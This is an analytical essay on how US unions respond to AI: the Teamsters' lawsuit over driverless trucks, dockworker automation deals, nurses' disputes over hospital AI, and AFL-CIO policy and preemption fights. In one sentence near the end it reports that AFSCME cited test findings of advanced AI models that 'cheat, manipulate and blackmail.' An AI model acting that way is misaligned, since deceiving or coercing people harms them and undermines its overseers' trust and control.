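The Teamsters' safety case rests mostly on a comparison with robotaxis. Peter Finn, co-chair of Teamsters California, said that evidence against the robotaxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, was mounting daily, and that the dangers are greater with trucks, which are up to 16 times heavier and move at highway speed. He is right about weight. A fully loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, so a software error that would dent a bumper if a car made it could kill several people if a truck did.

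The best evidence for having a person on board may come from cases where autonomous vehicles get stuck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the Assembly committee. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. A truck stopped in a freeway lane at night is much more dangerous than a taxi stopped on a city street, and a person in the cab could at least try to move the truck or put out warning triangles.

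The record on injuries is more favorable to the industry. According to the committee, companies reported 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths from 2021, when federal regulators began collecting reports, to mid-2026. Seven of the 218 involved serious injuries. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. In a 2024 study, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had about 90 percent fewer injury claims per mile than human drivers. Waymo had an interest in the result, but an insurer has reason to count claims correctly.

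All of that evidence concerns cars, and there is much less on trucks. Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar. Aurora maintained that the observer wasn't needed for safety. The Teamsters acknowledge in the complaint that, by the time of the lawsuit, Aurora had shown it could run a 1,000-mile route without a driver.

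Mileage on this scale can reveal frequent faults but provides almost no evidence about the risk of deaths. Large trucks in the United States are involved in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles, and a manufacturer that completes both of California's test stages will have driven one million. A truck as deadly as one with an average human driver would very probably cover that distance without killing anyone, and so would a truck five times as deadly. Most of the evidence about fatal risk therefore has to come from the safety case and the record of near misses, and the manufacturer supplies much of it.

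Neither side can show how driverless trucks compare with human drivers on the most important measure, and they disagree about what to do in the meantime. AB 316 would have kept a person in every cab for at least five years while the state gathered data, whereas the DMV's rules allow trucks to run without one after half a million miles.

The public seems to lean toward the union. Teamsters California cites a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a human operator. Another 2026 poll, by the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, found that 85 percent of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks, slightly more than were concerned about driverless cars. But 61 percent also said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about autonomous vehicles, which suggests that many people would accept trucks with nobody aboard if someone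 checked that they were safe.

The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) argues that the union is using public safety as a pretext for protecting jobs. It contrasts the lawsuit with the union's early history, when an organization of horse-team drivers took in motor drivers and retrained its members instead of fighting the automobile. The institute, which favors light regulation of new technology, concedes that the procedural complaint may have merit. It also claims that the union isn't asking for the missing study. That seems inconsistent with the union's request that the court declare the rules major, which would make the study compulsory.

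Other critics point to the drawbacks of requiring a driver. William Hall, who owns a trucking company at the Port of Oakland, told ABC7 that the industry's biggest problem was finding drivers, retaining them and keeping them out of accidents (*California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*, 2026). California had been the only state to prohibit large self-driving vehicles, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026), so companies developed them elsewhere. If the trucks turn out to be safer than human drivers, a rule that slows their adoption will lead to more deaths.

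R Street is surely right that the Teamsters care about jobs, as the union itself says, but that doesn't make the safety argument wrong. Drivers have an interest in believing that trucks need drivers, and Aurora has a similar interest in believing the opposite.

### Dockworkers at a chokepoint

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Its bargaining position is much stronger than the Teamsters'. A container ship has to unload at one of a few dozen ports, ILA members work at nearly all the big ones, and the employers bargain together through the United States Maritime Alliance. Shipping companies can divert some cargo to the Pacific coast, but doing so is slow and expensive, and the dockworkers there belong to another union that may refuse to handle it.

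In June 2024 the ILA broke off national contract talks because an automated gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama, was processing trucks without a union member. The old contract and its no-strike pledge expired at the end of September. About 45,000 dockworkers walked out on 1 October in the union's first coastwide strike since 1977, closing ports from Maine to Texas that handle roughly half of US container imports.

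The strike lasted three days. President Biden, with an election five weeks away, declined to seek a court order against it, and his administration pressed the employers for a better offer. The employers offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years, which would take the dockworkers' top basic wage from $39 to $63 an hour. The two sides extended the old contract until 15 January 2025 to settle the remaining issues, chiefly automation. In December, President-elect Donald Trump publicly sided with the union on automation. The parties reached a deal a week before the deadline, and almost 99 percent of voting members approved it.

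Harold Daggett, the union's president, had demanded an absolute ban on automation, but the contract, which runs until September 2030, bans only fully automated terminals and equipment. The previous contract had the same ban and defined such equipment as machinery "devoid of human interaction." Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, such as cranes that stack containers by themselves while a person supervises or finishes the lift. They have to staff it, reportedly by adding one dockworker for each additional crane of a certain type.

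This is a workplace-use limit, but because the contract covers nearly every large port on two coasts, it works almost like a deployment limit. It does not limit development, since the companies that make automated cranes can keep improving them and sell them to Rotterdam or Shanghai. The ILA will face better machines when it bargains again in 2030.

The Teamsters can't copy this strategy against driverless trucks. Many truck drivers are self-employed or have no union, and shippers can switch to another route or company. If union drivers struck over Aurora's trucks, Aurora would lose nothing and might well gain customers.

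### Money for machines in 1960

In the 1950s, dockworkers on the Pacific coast loaded most cargo by hand, under rules that protected their jobs but wasted a good deal of effort. Employers had to hire work gangs of a minimum size and limit how much each sling could carry. Sometimes dockworkers had to take cargo off a pallet and put it back, just so that union members had handled it.

Harry Bridges, who led what is now the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), thought machines would come whatever the union did, and that it should sell these rules while they were still worth something. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, the union gave up most of them and let employers introduce labor-saving equipment. In return, employers agreed to pay about $29 million over five and a half years.

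Some of the money was used to pay older men to retire. A longshoreman with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 on retiring at 65, more than a typical American family earned in a year. Some was used to guarantee minimum weekly earnings if machines reduced the available work. The employers also promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen because of the new methods.

The agreement succeeded on its own terms. Trade grew so quickly that the earnings guarantee was hardly needed, and productivity rose fast enough to make the deal a bargain for the employers. But the benefits went mainly to the men who were then fully registered. Those with partial registration got less, and people who would have become longshoremen ten years later got nothing and found far fewer openings. The labor peace ended in 1971, when the ILWU struck for more than four months as containers took over the docks.

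Since the 1960s, ILA members have also received royalties on containerized cargo as compensation for the work that containers removed. Daggett said in 2024 that he wanted a ban on automation, but the deal he signed combined bans, staffing guarantees and a very large raise.

### What money can settle

Container cranes threatened longshoremen's income, which employers could replace. The union doing the bargaining also represented most of the people who stood to lose. In that situation, a union will drop its demand to keep the machine out if the employer pays enough, even if it says at first that it won't.

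A demand that nobody build or use a dangerous system is different, because paying the union's members doesn't make the system any less dangerous. Suppose the truck companies offered every displaced California driver $200,000 and a pension. If the Teamsters objected only to the loss of jobs, they ought to accept a large enough offer. But no payment to drivers would answer the objection that an 80,000-pound truck may fail to detect a stopped car, because the people in the car would be in just as much danger.

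The Teamsters object on grounds of both safety and jobs. Victor Mineros, the other co-chair of Teamsters California, promised to keep fighting for "public safety and good jobs," and the national union also supports federal legislation to help workers whose jobs AI eliminates. A generous settlement for workers could therefore satisfy the demand about jobs and leave the demand about safety without its most powerful sponsor. Union officers could accept such a settlement without hypocrisy, since they are elected to look after their members, but motorists have no part in the negotiation.

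The truck case also blurs the distinction, because evidence can settle a demand about safety even when money can't. If driverless trucks ran for several hundred million miles and crashed half as often as human drivers, the road-safety argument for an operator in every cab would be weak, but the jobs argument would be as strong as before. Whether the Teamsters then dropped their demand would be the best test of which argument mattered more to them. AB 316 provided for something like this test, in the form of a DMV report after five years.

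Compensation also has some place in road safety. Truck crashes are frequent enough for insurers to price, they kill a few people at a time, and victims or their families can sue. Society accepts tens of thousands of road deaths a year partly on those terms. A truck rule therefore falls somewhere between the 1960 agreement and a pause on frontier AI. Weingarten's call for a pause concerns potentially catastrophic systems, and if the worst happened, there might be nobody left to compensate and no insurer able to pay. People also could not wait for a record of such catastrophes, as they could with truck crashes, before deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

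A union that cares mainly about jobs is a risky ally for people who want a development limit, because an AI company or a government could offer its members something other than a limit. But such a union is also persistent. The Teamsters kept campaigning after two vetoes, helped make driverless trucks an issue in a governor's race and then went to court. They probably wouldn't have put so much effort into road safety alone.

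## Public safety as a union demand: nurses and hospital AI

Nurses care for the people they say AI endangers, unlike truck drivers, who make public safety arguments on behalf of motorists they don't know. Nurses were among the first American workers to demand proof that AI tools are safe before employers use them. National Nurses United (NNU), the country's largest union of registered nurses, has more than 225,000 members. In 2024, NNU released a survey of its members and announced its president's call for an immediate pause on implementing AI in health care. The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), an NNU affiliate with about 45,000 members, made similar demands during a large strike in early 2026.

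NNU doesn't rule out that AI could help nurses, but it has been more hostile to AI than most American unions have, according to *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The union attributes this stance to its long experience with electronic health records, which Kaiser's California hospitals adopted in 2004 and which hospitals later used to automate some staffing and discharge decisions.

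### How a score changes a nurse's shift

Most of the software that nurses dispute draws on those records. National Nurses United's *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* objects to alerts that predict when a patient will get worse, and to "acuity" scores, which rate how ill patients are and help determine how many nurses a hospital schedules. It also objects to programs that write notes, care plans and the handoff report for the next shift. In remote monitoring, cameras and sensors track patients, and an algorithm alerts a nurse or technician elsewhere only if it finds something worrying.

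*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a night shift in which a nurse uses at least eight kinds of AI, including a scheduling system that nobody on staff can override. The nurse is a composite of real nurses' experiences, so the account shows the range of tools but not how common they are.

A nurse might have five patients, one of whom is recovering from bowel surgery. Software regularly recalculates this patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs and blood tests. When the score crosses a threshold, the nurse gets an alert, leaves another patient who is waiting for pain medicine, and examines the surgery patient. Hospital rules may also require a call to a doctor and a written report. If the alert is right, the surgery patient may get antibiotics hours earlier, but if it is wrong, the other patient has waited in pain unnecessarily.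 A hospital can lower the threshold to catch more cases, but this also causes more false alarms.

A low score can also harm a patient if it leads the nurse to check on them less often. A nurse quoted in a National Nurses United magazine called the alerts "a false sense of security" and said it was more effective to ask the nurses on a ward which patients worried them.

Acuity scores affect everyone on the ward. If software predicts that each of 24 patients needs six hours of nursing a day, the hospital needs twelve 12-hour shifts, or six nurses at a time with four patients each. If it predicts five hours, the hospital needs only five nurses at a time, with almost five patients each. A nurse who thinks the prediction is too low can't make up for it during the shift, because the sixth nurse isn't in the building. NNU says the scores also depend on up-to-date charts, which overworked nurses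 can't always keep, so a shortage on one shift may lead the software to underestimate the staffing needed on the next.

### Override, proof and a real nurse

In an April 2024 "bill of rights," National Nurses United demanded that nurses be able to override AI without risking discipline. The union called for mandatory testing and approval before any new technology goes on the market, with the burden of proof on developers and the organizations that use their products. It also demanded that unions be able to bargain over a tool before the hospital selects it.

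In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, the union's executive director justified these demands to senators with the precautionary principle (Castillo, 2023). This principle holds that society should guard against a threat to health even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. A hospital would therefore have to show that a tool is safe for the particular patients it will be used on.

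Castillo also argued that a right to override the software is not enough. She said hospitals and AI companies cite this right to make clinicians liable for mistakes, while limiting what clinicians can learn about the software. NNU therefore wants developers and employers to be liable. Federal law has also relied on clinicians since 2016, when it exempted some decision-support software from review by the Food and Drug Administration. The exemption applies only if a clinician can independently check the basis for a recommendation, which a nurse with five patients may not have time to do.

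NYSNA's slogan is "a real nurse" at the bedside. Its executive director, Pat Kane, warns that some tools record nurses at work to teach machines to do their jobs, and that nursing "as we know it will end" if technology takes over direct care.

### What hospitals have agreed to

Nurses have won AI terms at a number of hospitals, but the terms vary a great deal.

| Hospital | What nurses won |
|---|---|
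| Mission Hospital, North Carolina (2024) | No AI without union approval, according to NNU |
| South Shore University Hospital, New York | Nurses review AI before the hospital introduces it |
| University of California (2025) | Nurses take part in selecting and designing new tools |
| NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) | Nurses may use their own judgment; talks if AI directly reduces staff |
| Munson Medical Center, Michigan (2026) | Notice of new AI and a chance to discuss it |

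Mission's AI clause is the strongest. The nurses agreed to it during Hurricane Helene, when the hospital lost power for several days and staff kept charts on paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. Mission did not comment, so the description of the clause comes only from the union. Becker's Hospital Review's *25,000 U of California nurses ratify 4-year contract* also relies on the union for its account of the University of California terms, which run until January 2030. In Interlochen Public Radio's *Munson nurses ratify new 3-year deal, after months without a contract* (2026), a member of the bargaining team at Munson said the nurses had not won the power to refuse AI outright, but could question whether a tool was appropriate.

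The New York City strike began on 12 January 2026 and involved about 15,000 nurses at three hospital systems. About 10,500 of them, at Montefiore and Mount Sinai, approved contracts on 11 February, while those at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a similar proposal and stayed on strike for another ten days. Fortune (2026) reported that the February contracts included AI terms along with raises of more than 12 percent over three years, extra staff and protection from workplace violence, so it is hard to tell how much the nurses would have sacrificed for the AI terms alone.

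The NewYork-Presbyterian clause lets nurses who disagree with an AI recommendation follow their own clinical judgment. If AI "directly causes" a cut in staff, the two sides will "meet and discuss, in good faith" how to avoid it, according to Schreiber (2026), in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*. Schreiber writes for a socialist website that is hostile to the union's leaders, but the wording supports the complaint that the clause doesn't protect jobs, because the hospital could hold the meeting and still make the cut.

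### Twelve nurses at Montefiore

The new terms soon faced a test. When nurses in Montefiore's utilization review department returned from the strike, they had to start using Datavant software, which speeds up sending patients' records to insurers. Prism (2026) reported that the nurses assumed it was there to clear the backlog, but the hospital kept it after the backlog was gone. On 28 May Montefiore told all twelve nurses, including Marilyn Shuler, who had worked there for 39 years, that their positions would end in 45 days.

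Utilization review nurses work away from the bedside, reading patients' charts, explaining to insurers why a treatment is necessary and appealing when an insurer refuses to pay. If nobody does this well, patients can suffer because a surgery may be delayed or never approved. NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) quotes a union official at the hospital who called the layoffs a violation of the new contract.

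Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork, according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*. One nurse told the newspaper that managers had said Datavant wasn't AI, but Prism found that Datavant calls itself an AI platform on its website. Whether the software counts as AI could decide the case, because a clause about AI doesn't protect workers who are replaced by ordinary software or by a clerk clicking on files.

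The remedy may also be weak. A city council member who backed the nurses asked Montefiore to honor the contract by "engaging in meaningful discussion," which suggests that its clause, like NewYork-Presbyterian's, provides for talks. If so, the union could prove a violation and still win only talks. The Guardian covered the dispute in July. Supporters called rallies at hospitals around the country for 4 September, according to *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI* (2026), but the nurses had already lost their positions by then.

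### How accurate are the tools?

NNU's main evidence is its survey of more than 2,300 nurses and members, conducted between January and March 2024 and published that year. Half said their employer used software to measure patient acuity, and 69 percent of those said its results did not match their own assessments. About 12 percent received automated handoffs, and 48 percent of them reported mismatches. Where hospitals scored patients' risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40 percent of nurses said they could not change the score.

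Those answers are worrying, particularly the last, but they don't measure how often the tools were wrong. Either the nurse or the computer may be wrong when they disagree, and the figures don't show how often they disagreed. The union did not explain how it chose respondents, who were about 1 percent of its members, and nurses with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. Nurses' views may also depend on whether they have used the tools. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* describes a survey in which 53 percent of nurses who used AI trusted it for patient care, compared with 12 percent of those who didn't use it. Nurses may come to trust tools that work, or those who already trust AI may be more likely to use it.

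Clinical studies provide better evidence, but their results are mixed. Castillo told the senators that a sepsis alert used at hundreds of hospitals missed 67 percent of cases. The figure comes from Wong and colleagues (2021), who checked software from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records, against about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The software flagged about 181 stays, including only 22 of those with sepsis, and missed the other 44. It did identify some patients whom staff had been slow to treat. The stays date from 2018 and 2019, and Epic has since revised the software. But hospitals had adopted it widely before outsiders published a check on this scale, which is what NNU objects to.

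Kaiser, whose nurses have protested against its use of AI, has one of the best results from hospital AI. Its Northern California hospitals use a program that calculates every hour how likely each patient is to deteriorate. Nurses at a remote center review the alerts and call the hospital if they are concerned. Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied 19 hospitals as Kaiser introduced the program to them one by one. Among patients whose scores crossed the alert threshold, 15.8 percent died within 30 days where staff received alerts, compared with 20.4 percent where they did not. They estimated that the program prevented about 500 deaths a year. The study wasn't randomized, so other improvements in care may explain part of the difference.

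A randomized trial by Rossetti and colleagues (2025) is harder to dismiss. It covered 74 hospital units and about 61,000 patient stays, and found that patients' risk of death was roughly a third lower on units with an early-warning system. Transfers to intensive care rose, possibly because staff acted sooner. Besides vital signs, the system uses signs of concern in nurses' charting, such as extra checks on a patient during the night. In effect, it alerts the rest of the team to one nurse's concern, so it would stop working without nurses to observe patients and chart what they find.

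Clinicians rated a language model's handoff notes for emergency patients slightly lower for patient safety than doctors' notes, at 4.06 out of 5 compared with 4.50 (Hartman et al., 2024). The model was already old when the study came out, and current models would very likely do better.

These results support NNU's demand for testing. Hospitals can't tell a good alert from a bad one by reading marketing material, and the difference may be hundreds of lives. The results support a general pause much less, because a pause in 2016 would have stopped Kaiser's program along with Epic's. NNU's standard may also be too strict for any tool to meet. Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* reports that few algorithms, if any, currently meet it, and Castillo told the senators that no AI could be tuned finely enough to predict the right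 treatment for an individual patient.

There is also some evidence that clinicians who rely on AI gradually lose the skill to correct it. The head of the Massachusetts Nurses Association made this argument to Prism, and Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found something similar among doctors at four Polish clinics. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths 28 percent of the time before the clinics introduced an AI aid and 22 percent of the time afterward. The study did not involve nurses, but if the same thing happens on hospital wards, a contractual right to override AI will become less useful each year.

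### Are nurses protecting patients or jobs?

A critic could argue that the unions are using patients to protect jobs. The principles of National Nurses United (NNU) state that hands-on care "cannot and should not ever be automated," a position that leaves no room for evidence from clinical trials. The California Federation of Labor Unions cosponsored a state bill to protect health workers who question AI. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said the bill would ensure that AI tools "are controlled by humans and do not replace our jobs," according to NNU. NNU would also prefer more nurses to AI, and those nurses would presumably join a union.

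Having more nurses per patient seems to save lives. Aiken and colleagues (2002) found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with a 7 percent increase in surgical patients' odds of dying within 30 days. When a hospital uses an acuity score to justify putting fewer nurses on a shift, nurses and patients have much the same interests, so it hardly matters whose the union cares about more.

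The goals of protecting patients and saving nurses' jobs diverge at Montefiore. Shuler asked the hospital to stop the layoffs and to keep a licensed nurse on the final review of each case. The second request would protect patients, and the hospital could perhaps meet it with three or four nurses instead of twelve. A union concerned only with safety ought to accept that arrangement if the software proved reliable. NYSNA probably wouldn't, and its members would have good reason to be angry if it did.

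As in the truck dispute, a union's interest in protecting jobs doesn't make its safety argument wrong. Epic's alert missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, regardless of what NNU hoped to gain by pointing this out.

### From a hospital tool to a frontier model

Much of the nurses' argument would apply to frontier AI. They say that whoever profits from a risky technology should prove it safe, because it may hurt people who never chose it and can't inspect it. A supporter of a pause on frontier development could say the same about the general public. NNU's bill of rights already places the burden of proof on developers as well as hospitals, and Castillo wanted unions involved at every step of developing workplace technology.

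The right to override is a poor model for limits on frontier AI development. It protects a patient when a nurse can reject a bad recommendation. If criminals used a general-purpose model to break into a hospital's computers and lock its records, there would be no recommendation to reject. Even Mission's veto would not help, since the attack could happen even if the hospital had bought no AI.

Proof of safety is also harder to define for a frontier model than for a hospital tool. A sepsis alert does one job for a known group of patients, so researchers can count the cases it misses. A frontier model can do thousands of jobs, including some its developer never thought to test, and the worst outcomes people fear have never happened. A developer can test whether a model helps a novice make a dangerous virus, but a reassuring result may only mean that the testers asked the wrong questions. A rule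 that required developers to prove no catastrophe is possible would amount to a ban.

Approval before use is early enough for a sepsis alert, which can't hurt anyone until a hospital switches it on. But a frontier model could be dangerous before its release, if someone steals it or the developer uses it to build a more powerful successor. A regulator worried about that would have to step in before training, when there is no finished model to test. It would have to rely on the company's security, its plans for stopping and its forecasts from smaller models instead of anything like a clinical trial.

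In one respect, nurses might find a limit on AI development easier to support than the pause NNU requested in 2024. Kaiser's alert program is a fairly simple statistical model of hospital records and does not depend on frontier AI. It would keep running if developers stopped training more capable general-purpose models, whereas a pause on implementing AI in health care would prevent hospitals without such a program from adopting it.

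Nurses would also have less authority if they called for limits on model capabilities. Because they were on the ward, they can testify that a handoff report left out a patient's Covid infection. They have no experience of what a model might do after another year of training, and would have to rely on AI researchers. The American Federation of Teachers, which also represents nurses, has been willing to do so. NNU's bill of rights and its statement to the Senate ask for limits on AI in health care and at work, but not on how capable a general-purpose model may become.

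## What the AFL-CIO asks for

The AFL-CIO includes both National Nurses United and unions whose members wire data centers. It needs an AI policy that all of them can accept, or at least won't oppose.

The AFL-CIO can commit its own staff, money and name to a policy, but it can't bind its affiliates or stop one from lobbying on the other side. A union that dislikes the federation's direction can also leave and stop paying dues, as the Teamsters and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) did in 2005. SEIU returned in 2025, but the Teamsters stayed out. The federation's officers therefore have good reason to choose demands that nearly every affiliate can accept.

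### An agreement with Microsoft

In December 2023 the AFL-CIO announced a partnership on AI with Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft (2023) listed three goals: teaching union leaders about AI, bringing workers' views into its design, and shaping public policy on workers' skills.

Of these, the work on design comes closest to AI development. Microsoft promised to host "labor summits" where union leaders and workers would meet its AI developers and help design "worker-centered technology." It did not promise to delay or drop a product if the workers objected. Brady (2026) reported in *Can unions power the AI economy?* that Microsoft and the AFL-CIO now cooperate on areas such as training and responsible AI policies. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, told Brady that companies should "get workers in the lab," but in Brady's account she gave no example of a product that workers'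 advice had changed.

Microsoft also agreed to a framework for staying neutral when AFL-CIO unions try to organize its employees. The framework built on a deal the Communications Workers of America (CWA) had negotiated for video game workers. Neutrality may matter more than the summits, because a union of Microsoft's AI engineers could bargain with the company, while summit guests can only advise it.

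### Eight principles

The AFL-CIO published its first full AI program, *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers*, on 15 October 2025. It called the program a blueprint for employers and legislators on AI "in the workplace," and most of the eight principles apply only there. The table sorts the program's demands by the kind of limit they would impose.

| Principle | Main demands | Kind of limit |
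|---|---|---|
| Labor rights | Employers negotiate before adopting new technology and give notice of job cuts | Workplace-use |
| Guardrails at work | Human review of automated decisions, consent to data collection, testing before and during use | Workplace-use |
| Copyright | No training on creative works without consent and pay | Restricts training data, not capability |
| Workforce training | Apprenticeships and retraining with unions in a central role | None |
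| Worker voice in research and development | Unions take part in publicly funded AI research | None |
| Transparency and accountability | Explanations, a right to override AI, liability for employers and AI companies | Mostly workplace-use |
| Government purchasing | No public money for unsafe systems, and talks with unions before agencies adopt AI | Workplace-use, in public agencies |
| Civil rights and democracy | A bar on discriminatory uses and serious consequences for undermining democracy | Deployment |

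Liability would probably affect frontier developers more than any of the federation's other demands. The AFL-CIO wants courts or regulators to impose large financial penalties when AI harms workers or the public, partly so that companies build safer systems. A developer that expected to pay for a disaster might test a model for longer or hold it back. But liability leaves those decisions to the developer, and it works badly for harms so large that the company could never pay for them.

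### A voice in research, but no veto

In its principle on research and development, the AFL-CIO asks government to require taxpayer-funded AI research to include workers and unions. The federation argues that workers know their jobs better than "a distant engineer" and that developers who ignore them produce botched technology. The principle could be read as a claim to power over what AI companies build.

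Suppose a federal agency pays a university to build software that schedules home-care visits. Under this principle, home-care workers would join the project early. They might point out that visits to patients with dementia often run long, and the engineers could allow for that before anyone bought the software. If the university excluded the workers, the government could presumably withhold the grant. But if the workers concluded that nobody should build the software, the principle would give them no way to stop it. They would have influence over the design, as the union members of Kaiser's task force do, but not a veto like the one nurses say they won at Mission Hospital.

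The restriction to public money also leaves out most frontier AI, since private investors and company revenue pay for the largest training runs. In the introduction to the principles, the federation does call for worker input into research and development generally. It also writes that Americans have the power to shape "how, when and if" new technology is deployed. That covers whether a tool is put into use, but not whether a company may build it.

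Worker input could even speed up AI development. A tool that suits its users will sell better than one they hate, and the developer can spend the income on its next model. Unions may find that worthwhile if the tool improves their members' jobs, but people who want a pause should not count worker input as a step toward one.

### Resolution 7

The AFL-CIO held a Workers First AI Summit in March 2026, according to The Stand's *Polling shows massive support for workers-first AI protections* (2026). In June it held its convention, which meets every four years, in Minneapolis. The federation's eight principles did not change after the summit, but the convention's resolution on jobs prefaced them with a broader claim.

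The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* calls for a future in which working people decide "how and whether" AI is "developed and deployed." The federation's October wording covered whether AI is deployed, but not whether it is developed. Taken literally, the new wording would give workers a say in whether a company trains its next model. The federation also promises to stop technology billionaires from "recklessly unleashing untested and potentially dangerous technologies."

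The specific demands that follow are much narrower, and none would slow a training run. The federation wants worker-centered laws in every state, a stronger safety net for people who lose work, and a share of the economic gains for workers. It also wants governments to keep AI from making decisions about people's rights, which is a limit on how public agencies use it.

The AFL-CIO's demand that employers bargain over "the development and deployment of AI and technology in the ..." is ambiguous. It most naturally applies to employers that build software for their own staff, such as a hospital system that would have to negotiate with its nurses while developing a note-taking tool. But AI companies are employers too, and if their researchers had a union, they could argue that the demand covers the models they build at work. The federation probably didn't have these researchers in mind, and whether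 an AI company would have to bargain over such a demand is a separate legal question.

The follow-up work has focused mainly on employment. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the federation's technology policy arm, has joined the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to unions, and two other groups in publishing a series of policy briefs. The first covers unemployment insurance. The second, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, came out on 30 November 2026, the day before Weingarten called for a pause. It mainly recommends strengthening bargaining through bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which Resolution 7 also supports. Versions of that bill in earlier Congresses would have lifted the ban on secondary boycotts. Lifting the ban might give unions more power over AI companies than the eight principles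 would.

The Tech Institute has also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which goes further on AI development than the federation's own principles do.

### What AFSCME and Washington's unions kept

Two other labor organizations adapted the program in resolutions from the summer of 2026. One is the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), a large AFL-CIO affiliate that represents government workers. The other is the Washington State Labor Council, the AFL-CIO's state branch. Public employees in Washington State have a particular grievance because state law leaves decisions about technology to management, so their unions can't insist on bargaining over them.

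AFSCME's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026) resolves to insist that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining for public workers. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools That Supplement Workers* (2026) demands the right to bargain over the decision to introduce AI at all, wherever it affects wages, hours or working conditions. This right would be a strong limit on workplace use if unions could get it, because most employers would rather discuss the effects of a tool they have already bought.

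They also look to taxes on AI to pay for the harm it does. AFSCME favors taxing the AI industry to support displaced workers. The Washington council wants to explore a tax on every contract or subscription that includes AI, which would apply to a dentist's office with an AI phone line as well as to Microsoft. AFSCME goes further than the council by opposing both large public subsidies for data centers and federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

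Neither organization took up the wider claim in Resolution 7. The Washington council copied all eight principles with small additions, but it wants workers to help decide "how AI is developed and used," omitting "whether." AFSCME came close to the subject of frontier AI when it listed among its reasons that AI systems have been found to "cheat, manipulate and blackmail." AI companies and outside researchers have reported such behavior in tests of advanced models, and people who want a pause often cite those tests. AFSCME used these findings to argue for rules on AI in government offices.

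### The fight over state laws

In Congress, the federation has most consistently opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. In June 2025, a budget bill contained a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The AFL-CIO (2025) and a group of national unions, including the actors' and musicians' unions, told senators that states were "our last line of defense" while Congress failed to act. Two senators then offered to shorten the ban to five years. The federation rejected the compromise in its *Letter Supporting Amendment That Would Strike State-Level AI Regulation Ban* and asked for the whole provision to be removed. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

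In November the idea came back as a possible addition to the annual defense bill, and the AFL-CIO wrote again on behalf of 64 unions. Congress left it out. President Trump then signed an executive order meant to block state AI laws, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*.

These campaigns are better evidence of unity than of leverage. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general also opposed the ten-year ban, and the 99–1 vote suggests that almost nobody wanted to defend it by the end. It was also easy for unions to unite, because no union loses work by opposing preemption. Even so, when the Tech Institute and its partners gathered signatures in April 2026 for a letter asking Congress to make federal AI rules "a floor, not a ceiling," no building trades union was among the 40 organizations that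 signed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, added its name later, but the letter is about employers' use of AI.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate use and deployment. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. They would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

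Labor, industry and civil society groups opposed the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Weingarten and Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said "Hard no" in a joint statement that echoed the AFL-CIO's. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, they called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense.

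By opposing the draft, unions defended states' power to restrict how companies build frontier models, although the federation has not asked states to do so. The draft would have stopped states from limiting development, but it would apparently have spared nearly every state law that unions have sought, such as rules on automated firing, because those laws govern use. Unions may have distrusted the distinction between development and use, and other critics argued that the clause would reach further than its sponsors claimed. Unions may also have feared that a three-year ban on one kind of law would make a broader ban easier to pass.

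Their stand also had a drawback for anyone worried about catastrophe, since the draft contained federal duties for frontier developers. In September, Senate negotiators offered a more tempting version of the same exchange, a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A federation would refuse that bargain if it put state workplace laws first, though it might accept if its priority were frontier safety.

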